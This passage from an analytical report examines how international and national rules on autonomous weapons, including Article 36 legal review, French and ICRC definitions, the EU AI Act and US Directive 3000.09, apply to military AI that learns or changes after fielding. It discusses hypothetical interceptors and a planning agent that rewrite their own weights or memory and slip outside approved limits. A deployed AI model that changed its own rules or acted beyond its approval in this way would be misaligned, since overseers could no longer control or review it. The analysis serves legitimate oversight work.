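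"Human expectations" is also a difficult standard. If a developer announces that the system may do almost anything, no behaviour could exceed expectations. The full list is narrower still, because a weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable. A learning weapon with a working off switch would not meet the definition. A state can therefore easily support a ban on such weapons while developing others that learn.

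French texts focus on whether a weapon can change its own instructions. In 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework set for its use, especially those for engaging targets, and can decide to act without any assessment of the situation by military command. In the Geneva talks, France has similarly described weapons that set their own objectives, or change their initial programme or mission framework without human validation.

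A planning agent that rewrites its own instructions fits the words "operating rules" better than a camera model does, because the agent's rules are sentences people can read. For the camera model, it is again unclear whether new weights amount to a new rule about targets. Neither system would meet the committee's full definition if commanders still assessed the situation before each attack. The committee also wrote of systems *programmed* to be capable of such changes, and a model that begins to attack helicopters because its training went wrong was arguably never programmed to do so.

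Germany took a more demanding view in 2018, when it told the Geneva group that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was an indispensable attribute of an autonomous weapon. None of the interceptor's software would count as self-aware, so this definition would exclude all four kinds of change. By 2022 Germany had moved towards the French approach, joining France and five other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That proposal emphasises command rather than whether the weapon learns.

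### Predictable effects and the ICRC

In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This standard applies to both frozen and learning systems. A frozen camera model that fails on slightly unusual images might not meet it, while an autopilot with two bounded parameters probably would. Meeting it would be harder for a network that trains in flight or an agent with a growing memory store, because testers cannot predict how far the system's decisions will depart from those of the accepted version.

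The ICRC took the same approach in its August 2026 working paper, which contains no separate rule on learning. It asked states to keep a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also wanted to keep requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The December draft omitted the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" from the measures on human control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for them to be restored. The July draft included all four. The version of 3 September kept the first three but dropped "explainable", which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted.

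"Traceable" may be the most useful of the four for systems that learn. According to the United Nations transcript, a representative of Nottingham University proposed defining it as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Reconstructing what a learning system did requires knowing the weights or memory it had at the time. A strict traceability rule would therefore require much of the record-keeping that learning systems need, even without a definition of learning.

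### Adaptiveness in civilian definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 to add that such systems differ in their autonomy and in their "adaptiveness after deployment". Its explanatory memorandum gives the example of speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system similarly "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a model that does not change in use also counts as AI. The Act's introductory notes explain adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use".

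The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not govern the interceptor. Its wording is still worth comparing with the military texts because it refers to change in the system rather than in the model. A planning agent that saves notes would count as changing during use, provided its memory store is part of the system. Retraining between missions is less clear, because the product changes after deployment but people make the change, so "self-learning" describes it poorly. A simple wind correction might not count as AI, since the Act's definition excludes software that only follows human-written rules.

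The Act also covers approval of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. The provider can specify certain changes in advance, and an assessor can examine them along with the original product. Changes within those limits do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices are similar. Armed forces could use this approach for an autopilot with bounded parameters, but it would be much harder to apply to a network whose future weights nobody can describe in useful detail.

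### Technique, effect or approval

These texts use three criteria to decide which changes deserve special treatment: the technique that produces the change; its effect on the mission, targets or performance; and the absence of human approval. The Geneva draft combines all three, with machine learning as the technique, mission parameters as what is affected, and human intervention as the safeguard. The table applies each criterion separately.

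| Kind of change | Technique: does the system use machine learning during operations? | Effect: does the change alter the mission, targets or performance? | Approval: does the change take effect without human approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining between missions | No, training ends before use | Yes, if the model recognises targets differently | No, unless approval is only nominal |
| On-board parameter adaptation | Usually not | No for a wind correction, yes for a detection threshold | Yes, unless approving the rule is enough |
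| Online weight update | Yes | Yes, if targets or error rates change | Yes, unless approving the rule is enough |
| Agent with a memory store | Only if learning includes changes to stored text | Yes, once a note changes its advice | Yes, unless people review the notes first |

An inspector can apply a rule about technique before anything goes wrong. She can look for a training program in the fielded software and compare the fingerprint of the weights before and after a flight. She does not have to wait for a rare error or get agreement on which changes are significant. But engineers can often produce the same effect by other means. The planning agent would pass this inspection on both Mondays, although its advice had changed from eight interceptors to four. The rule would also treat the 23 bounded weights on NASA's F-15 the same as a vision network with millions of weights.

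One argument for defining learning by its effects is that they are the reason to regulate it. A helicopter crew is in the same danger whether the interceptor's error comes from new weights, a changed threshold or a bad note. A rule about effects would not cover harmless corrections, and states would not have to rewrite it whenever engineers invented a new way for software to learn. It would cover the planning agent as soon as a note changed how many interceptors the agent recommends. But effects can be hard to notice, since a bad note can go unused for weeks and a rare error may not appear in a long series of tests.

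Requiring approval ties each change to a person who can refuse it and answer for it. This fits a principle in the Geneva drafts that states and individuals cannot transfer responsibility to machines. The requirement works equally well for weights and text. An agent would meet it if a reviewer accepted its notes each morning, but not if it saved the same notes automatically. The difficulty is deciding what people must approve. If they have to approve every change, an autopilot cannot correct for a gust. If approving the update rule is enough, one signature could cover every set of weights a network might reach.

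Effect and approval work better together than either does alone. Software could let the planning agent save notes freely but hold back any note that changed the agent's recommendations in a standard set of recorded raids until a person had reviewed it. The white-drone note would fail that check on Tuesday night if the set included a raid with white drones, while most routine notes would pass without review. A harmful note could still get through if none of the recorded raids resembled the one in which it mattered. A camera model that retrains itself during a 20-second pursuit leaves no time for review, so such a rule would in practice mean keeping the weights fixed until the interceptor had landed.

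## When a change requires a new legal review

The Geneva measures on human control are not binding, but most states already have a binding duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A weapon that changes in service complicates this check because lawyers have to decide when the changed weapon counts as new, and the change may take effect before anyone can consult them.

### Article 36 and the states it binds

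The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon whose use would be prohibited in all circumstances must stay out of service. If the prohibition would apply only in some circumstances, reviewers attach conditions. They might, for example, approve the interceptor drone only for airspace closed to civil aircraft.

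Reviewers of a rifle or a shell mainly ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. An autonomous weapon replaces part of the judgement that the law expects of soldiers, so its reviewers must also consider the rules on targeting. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. The interceptor could misidentify a civilian rescue helicopter as an attack drone, or its wreckage could fall on a crowded street.

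A legal review is narrower than a performance test. If new weights make the interceptor miss more jet drones, commanders should worry, but the change does not make using it unlawful. Even shooting down a friendly military helicopter does not breach the rules that protect civilians. Lawyers therefore need to know how often the changed interceptor attacks civil and medical aircraft, which the law protects, rather than its overall disagreement rate. International law sets no maximum for how often this may happen, though some specialists argue that a machine must do at least as well as a trained operator.

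More than 170 states, including Ukraine and Russia, are parties to the protocol, but far fewer seem to comply with Article 36. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they are.

The United States is not a party and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. Buchan thinks every state still has a narrower duty to review a weapon before fielding it. All states must respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it, and in Buchan's view they cannot do so without such a review. This duty would cover only humanitarian law and would start later than the Article 36 duty, which begins when a state first studies a weapon.

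US practice is stricter than the official US view of the law. The United States reviewed weapons before the protocol existed, and Pentagon policy now requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute article on autonomous weapons by two Army lawyers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough. They argue that a state's other commitments, such as not using unlawful weapons and training its forces in the law, imply a responsibility to assess new weapons. But a government can change its policy without breaking a treaty, so the US requirement is easier to loosen than Article 36.

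### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 does not define "new". States known to conduct reviews generally include modified weapons, but they use different standards for which modifications require a review. The table applies several of these standards to an interceptor that engineers have retrained to recognise a jet-powered attack drone.

| Standard | What triggers a new review | Does the retrained interceptor need one? |
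|---|---|---|
| ICRC guide, 2006 | A change that alters the weapon's function, or a modification after an earlier review | Yes, on the second ground |
| British Ministry of Defence, 2016 | Any change in use or capability | Yes, it can now find jet drones |
| US Army | A modification by soldiers that substantially changes intended use or anticipated effects | Probably not, unless it now endangers other aircraft |
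| Buchan | A material change | Depends on what else it now attacks |

Buchan gives two examples to show which changes are "material". Software that defends a state's own computer networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone that engineers make smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. On this basis, Buchan rejects the view that legal review should extend across a weapon's whole life, including its time in service. Australia's 2024 guide adopts that view for autonomous weapons.

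This is a reasonable reading of the word "new", but it is hard to apply to a neural network. It is easy to see that a drone has become lighter, but only testing can show whether new weights have moved the network's boundary between "drone" and "helicopter". A state that applies Buchan's test to a learning weapon therefore needs continuous technical checks for material changes, even if the law does not require continuous legal review.

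Conditions of use can also go out of date. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. A reviewer could turn these test results into a checklist for commanders. If the vehicle then learned from a month of driving in rain, it might become more accurate in rain and less accurate in sunshine. Commanders who followed the checklist would then be using the vehicle in the weather where it was less accurate.

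### How far ahead a review has to look

Some legal scholars have proposed a way to apply Article 36 to weapons that learn in use. Their argument has six steps:

1. A legal review is meant to prevent unlawful use, so it has to come before the weapon behaves in a new way in combat.
2. A single review before fielding would have to cover everything the weapon might ever learn. For all but the most tightly constrained systems, there are too many possible events and responses to examine.
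3. A state can instead review the weapon repeatedly while it is in service, provided that each review covers its present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review.
4. This requires limits on learning and a review schedule that matches the speed of learning.
5. Between reviews, the weapon may get better at pursuing a fixed goal if this does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour.
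6. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or creates a different kind of risk, requires a new review.

One example is a weapon that locates and shoots targets. It is allowed to learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, but not to engage targets closer to civilians than the first review assumed, even if that would let it destroy more targets.

The first four steps are persuasive because they keep the preventive purpose of Article 36 without requiring reviewers to foresee a weapon's entire service life. They also let reviewers calculate when the next review is due. Suppose tests show that the interceptor attacks protected aircraft in at most 0.1 percent of encounters, and reviewers will accept no more than 0.5 percent. If engineers can prove that the learning from one flight never adds more than 0.01 percentage points to that rate, the interceptor can make 40 flights before its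 next review. If one flight could add five percentage points, even a review before every flight could not guarantee that the interceptor stayed within the limit.

The figure of 0.01 is hard to prove. It has to come from a limit built into the system, because a learning system with a good record can still change suddenly. A schedule based on the customer-service agent's first 50 rounds of conversation would have missed the agent's collapse at round 60. Engineers do not know how to build a useful limit for a large vision network that updates all its weights.

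### Who establishes that legal risk has not risen

The fifth step exempts an improvement from review if it does not raise legal risk. To apply this exemption, someone has to do much of the legal review anyway, because a large part of the review's purpose is to find out whether a weapon has become more likely to attack civilians.

Requiring a fixed goal does little to solve this. An interceptor's goal can remain "hit attack drones" while the set of objects it classifies as attack drones grows. The Geneva clause on mission parameters has the same ambiguity. The software's own measure of improvement isn't a reliable test either, because a network that trains on its own confidence can become more confident and less accurate at the same time. Even learning to aim ahead of a moving target changes who is in danger. On a busy road, shots that miss a military vehicle may now land in front of it instead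 of behind it, where someone else may be driving.

Counting a different kind of risk as a reason for review creates a further problem, because most updates exchange some errors for others. Suppose testers have recorded 9,000 encounters with airliners and 1,000 with rescue helicopters:

| | Airliners attacked | Rescue helicopters attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 0 | 10 |
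| After the update | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The total risk has fallen, but helicopter crews face a danger that did not exist before. If every such trade-off required a new review, hardly any update would be exempt, but a test based only on total risk would not count the new danger to the crews.

A better arrangement is for lawyers to set a maximum error rate for each kind of protected aircraft during the first review. Testers independent of the developer would then check each new version, and the case would return to the lawyers if the version exceeded a limit or did something the limits did not cover. This removes much of the circularity, because the legal judgement comes first and later checks only apply it. But the arrangement requires a pause between changing the model and using it, which is possible when people retrain the model on the ground but not when it trains itself during a pursuit.

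Researchers have worked on automated tests that would let a weapon report what it has learned and show when it might need a new review. Such a report could show how much the model's weights have changed, or how often the current model disagrees with the accepted one. It could not reliably identify an object as a helicopter if the model had just learned to classify it as a drone.

### Verification in use and limits on loosening

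The legal scholars Vestner and Rossi described a more continuous alternative in 2021. A state would certify a learning weapon for a limited set of scenarios and acknowledge that testing had not covered everything. Developers would then monitor the weapon in operation and report to regulators, who could evaluate it again and order corrections. While the weapon was running, software would check it against its specifications.

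Verification in use would give reviewers evidence from real conditions, which they badly need, and give commanders a way to keep control of the weapon. Vestner and Rossi also expected it to keep unpredictable behaviour from leading to violations of the law, which is too optimistic. A run-time monitor usually has no independent way to tell a rescue helicopter from a drone, so a violation may be discovered only after the helicopter has been shot down. Verification in use is a good addition to a review before fielding, but a poor replacement for one.

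In 2018 William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, wrote that a weapon may learn to detect civilians and civilian objects more reliably, but must not learn to loosen limits that reflect targeting law. For other kinds of learning, he wrote, testers should determine how the weapon's learning is limited and whether every possible result would comply with the law.

Boothby's rule is easy to apply to a single threshold. Given the same images, an interceptor that attacks only objects scoring above 0.75 will attack nothing that it would have spared at 0.70, so raising the threshold tightens the limit and lowering it loosens it. A change in the weights usually does both, because the new model rejects some targets that the old one allowed and allows others that it rejected. Letting a frozen copy of the accepted model block attacks would satisfy Boothby's rule, but it would remove much of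 the benefit of learning.

Tightening a system's targeting criteria can also harm civilians. An interceptor that has learned to require more certainty about its target may break off late and come down over a crowded district. For the cases in between, Boothby wanted every possible result of learning to be tested, which is feasible for a few bounded parameters but not for millions of weights.

### Tanks under tyres and delegated review

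These standards can quickly come into conflict, as in the symposium scenario where an enemy disguises tanks with tyres. McKee and Colclough write in the Lieber Institute article that forces may have to update their weapons within hours, but the Army sends its legal reviews to one central office. They call it a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They also ask when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics should require a new review, and leave that decision to the Army.

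Under the Army's present rule, the retrained weapon probably does not need a new legal review, because it is still meant to destroy tanks and its anticipated effects are the same. Under Boothby's standard it does need attention, because it will now attack objects it used to ignore. If engineers trained it on pictures of tanks under tyres, it might also attack a farm lorry carrying tyres, or a barricade civilians have built from them. Boothby's standard is better for identifying the danger here. The review could be short, since lawyers would mostly need to know how often the new version attacks civilian vehicles loaded with tyres.

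McKee and Colclough offer three ways to speed up reviews:

- Legal advisers in military units could write preliminary reviews, with final approval further up as the weapon matures.
- Headquarters could delegate some kinds of review to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war. In one version, headquarters would review the basic system and the theatre would review later modifications.
- The central office could set up a faster board that uses AI to sort requests and put urgent ones first.

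The second proposal is the most promising for retrained models. Lawyers at headquarters would have time to study the basic system and the method for changing it, and lawyers in the theatre would know which civilian vehicles use the local roads. But delegation shortens only the legal part of the work, and one day of trials would still be too short to rule out rare errors.

Buchan accepts that commanders may conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will always know enough to assess complex AI. They may be unable to reach the engineers or to judge a weapon against every relevant branch of law. A unit lawyer would be much better placed with a list of required tests from headquarters than with general authority to approve an update.

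### Senior approval of modified weapons

The United States has a separate approval process for some autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They include the Pentagon's head of policy and the country's second-highest military officer. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environments or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, putting it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

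The list covers the case of tanks hidden under tyres, because the tyres are a new enemy countermeasure. Whether the updated weapon needs new approval still depends on how officials worded the first approval. Approval for use against "tanks, including camouflaged tanks" probably covers the update, but approval for use against two particular models without camouflage may not. Broad wording avoids further reviews, but it also means officials have approved versions they have not seen.

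"Algorithms" is harder to interpret. Some engineers would say that the algorithm is the network's layout and training procedure, and that the weights are data. On that reading, an interceptor could replace all its weights in flight without changing its algorithm. A wider reading would include the weights, but officials would still have to decide how much they must change to require a new review. The directive gives no measure. The numerical distance between the old and new weights would be a bad one, since a small change can alter an important decision. The rate of attacks on protected aircraft would be a better measure.

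Many interceptors would not need senior approval. The directive exempts weapons that defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and an operator can stop an engagement. An interceptor guarding an air base would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one guarding a city would. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approval process when the military need is urgent. Neither the exemption nor the waiver removes the separate duty to conduct a legal review of an "intended" modification. The word "intended" fits changes that people plan, but it is doubtful whether it covers an unforeseen change that the weapon makes to itself.

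The Pentagon may since have replaced this wording, because its deadline for a rewrite was in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. Congress has considered making the process harder to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June to write the existing review process into law. The committee's draft would also require weapons to keep records of their target selection and require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. Those records would help reviewers notice unplanned changes. The House version was less specific, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

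### Changes approved in advance

Civil regulators can approve some changes in advance. Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

The FDA's change control plans for medical devices require a manufacturer to state, for each planned modification, whether it will happen automatically and whether it will be the same on every device or vary from one hospital to another. Those are good questions to ask about a drone fleet too. However, the AI devices on the US market in late 2024 did not learn in use, so experience with them provides little evidence about automatic changes.

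A comparable plan for the interceptor's camera model might have four parts:

- Engineers may add footage of new uncrewed attack aircraft.
- They may not add crewed aircraft as targets, lower the detection threshold or extend the area of use.
- Each new version must attack nothing in 3,000 fresh, independent encounters with protected aircraft, including 300 with the type that most resembles the new drone.
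- If a version fails, or the plan does not cover the change, the lawyers review it again.

Passing would support limits of 0.1 percent for protected aircraft overall and 1 percent for the most similar type, according to the formula for clean runs. Lawyers could decide in the first review whether these limits were strict enough. Testers with suitable recordings could then check a new version against them overnight, subject to the usual limitations of replay.

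Article 36 does not clearly rule this out. It requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be lawful but prescribes no method, and one determination can cover a limited family of versions. The plan would also satisfy the requirement to look ahead, because the lawyers would have considered the permitted changes before they happened.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Patients do not try to deceive a scanner, but an enemy may build a drone that looks like a civil aircraft, and old test recordings would not include it. A medical regulator is also independent of the manufacturer, whereas in an armed force the reviewer, the tester and the commander who wants the update may all answer to the same ministry, and the public may never see the plan. Each plan should therefore have an expiry date, and lawyers should review it before that date if the enemy changes tactics.

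### Retrained recognisers and adaptive autopilots

Advance approval suits a retrained recogniser well, because each version stays fixed long enough for people to test it. A version that stays within the approved plan needs no new legal review. Teaching the interceptor to attack crewed helicopters does require a new review, because the law protects some of them and the model may be unable to tell which. Small losses in performance can add up over many updates, so lawyers also have to compare each version with the one they last reviewed, not only with its predecessor.

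An autopilot that corrects for wind or damage rarely needs a new review, because the first review can cover the adaptation rule, its fixed limits and the reset at landing, and therefore every later correction. The lawyers' main concern would be where a badly controlled interceptor might fall, so they would need to know if engineers widened the limits and the drone could then drift further from its path. A rule that lowers the detection threshold lets the interceptor attack more objects, so the review would have to assume the lowest permitted threshold throughout, even if the rule has a range and a reset.

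### Weights that the interceptor updates itself

When the camera model trains in flight, nobody can examine the new weights before they guide the interceptor, so the first review has to cover every set of weights the model might reach before people check it again. Resetting the model to the reviewed weights before each launch limits the changes to those that one flight can produce, so lawyers have to anticipate 20 seconds of training instead of several months.

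States normally review a type of weapon, but without a reset, interceptors that each learn from their own flights are no longer alike. It then becomes unclear what the review should cover. Showing that each of 100 interceptors attacks protected aircraft in no more than 0.1 percent of encounters would take 300,000 encounters with no such attack, and the results would be out of date as soon as the fleet flew again.

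Restricting where the interceptor flies is more practical. If it operates only over the sea, in an area that civil aircraft have left, a change in its weights can do much less harm to civilians. A monitor with fixed software can enforce the boundary, and lawyers do not have to predict what the model will learn about helicopters, since there will be none in the area. Buchan suggests that reviewers who cannot get satisfactory explanations of an AI system might restrict it to stable and predictable environments. Such restrictions provide the strongest legal case for allowing learning in flight, but they do not help a city much, because rescue helicopters may have to fly during a raid and wreckage falls on the streets whatever the model has learned.

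### Whether a planning agent is a means of warfare

A planning agent cannot fire a weapon, so lawyers have to establish that Article 36 applies to it before they ask whether a new memory requires a review. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which in humanitarian law include acts of violence in defence. Software is part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon. Buchan classifies the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defences as a weapon system because they form an unbroken chain from identifying a rocket to engaging it. With the planning agent, a crew decides on every launch, which breaks that chain.

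The agent could still be a means of warfare. Buchan uses a common definition of this term, which covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Under this definition, software that maps terrain or helps a ship to navigate is not a means of warfare. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and buildings as targets, do meet the definition, even though people make the final decisions. An agent that recommends which incoming aircraft to intercept is similar. Although its purpose is defensive, the interceptors it recommends still carry out attacks in the legal sense. A party to the protocol should therefore review it.

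US policy leads to a different result because the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. A planning agent that only advises a crew would probably not need a weapons review, and the Pentagon's Agent Network probably wouldn't either if its agents only offer options to commanders. CSIS argues that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to software that selects targets and directs force, but even that definition would not clearly cover an agent whose every recommendation needs human approval. Lawyers could still examine the agent, because US acquisition policy also requires information systems to comply with the law.

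Suppose the agent does fall under Article 36, and it saves the note that white drones are decoys. The note makes it recommend too few interceptors, which could be fatal for people in the city. This is a serious military error but probably not a reason for a new weapons review, because failing to intercept a drone is not an unlawful attack on civilians, and the state's duty to protect its own population depends on what is feasible. A note that "slow aircraft near the river are always drones" probably would be a reason, because it could lead a crew to fire at a rescue helicopter. Both notes are one sentence long and leave the weights unchanged, so a lawyer can't tell which one matters from their length or the fingerprint of the weights.

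Reviewers could approve the agent with a read-only memory, or require a person to check any note that would change which aircraft it recommends attacking. They could also control changes by suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum states that agencies must ensure that nobody without prior approval can modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This should stop a company from replacing the agent's model without permission, but it probably does not cover notes the agent writes itself. The approving official also need not be a lawyer.

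The agent's memory may also contain the conditions under which lawyers approved it. If one condition was the order not to intercept drones above the hospital, and a summary of the memory left it out, the agent would be outside its legal approval even though nobody had decided to change anything. Lawyers can guard against this by requiring engineers to put such conditions into separate software that checks every recommendation and that the agent cannot rewrite.
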